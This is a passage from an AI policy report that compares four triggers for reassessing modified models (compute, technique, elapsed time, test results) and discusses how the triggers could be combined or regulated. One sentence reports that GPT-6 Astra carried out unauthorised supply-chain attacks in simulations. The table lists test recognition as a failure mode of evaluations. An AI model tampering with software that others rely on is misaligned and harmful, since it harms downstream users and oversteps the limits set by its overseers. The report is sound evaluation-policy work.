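- **Watching real use.** Signatories of the Code already have to do this, but they learn of a problem only after release.

A screening set also needs tests of propensities, which benchmarks of ability miss. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks involve tampering with software that others rely on.

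### The four triggers compared

| Trigger | Cost of applying it | When it gives an answer | How outsiders could check it | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Low | Before training, from the budget | Chip and cloud records, if they can get them | Misses cheap improvements and new tools; flags large but harmless training runs |
| Technique | Low for a list of techniques, higher with a consequence scan | When the company plans the change | Mostly from the company's own records | Treats harmless and dangerous uses of a technique alike; misses techniques not on the list |
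| Elapsed time | Almost nothing to apply, but a full assessment falls due each time | On a date known in advance | A calendar and the date of the last report | Too late for a sudden jump; unnecessary if little has changed |
| Test results | Low for automated tests, high for expert trials | After a version exists | By repeating the tests, with access to the model | Noise, weak elicitation, test recognition and abilities that nobody tested |

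The triggers fail in different cases, which is a reason to use several together. A company could run its automated tests whenever it trained the model with more than a small amount of compute, gave it a new tool or went three months without a test, and begin a full assessment if a test gave a worrying result. A false alarm from any of the first three triggers would then lead only to a few hours of automated testing. The Code lets signatories design their trigger points this way.

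A regulator would find it harder to impose the same scheme on every firm that modifies a model. Compute and dates are easy to write into a rule, but a threshold for test results has to name the test. A named test can become too easy for models within months, as Zero Energy did, and developers could train for it. The regulator would have to either keep replacing the tests and publishing new thresholds, or let companies choose their own and review their reasons afterwards.
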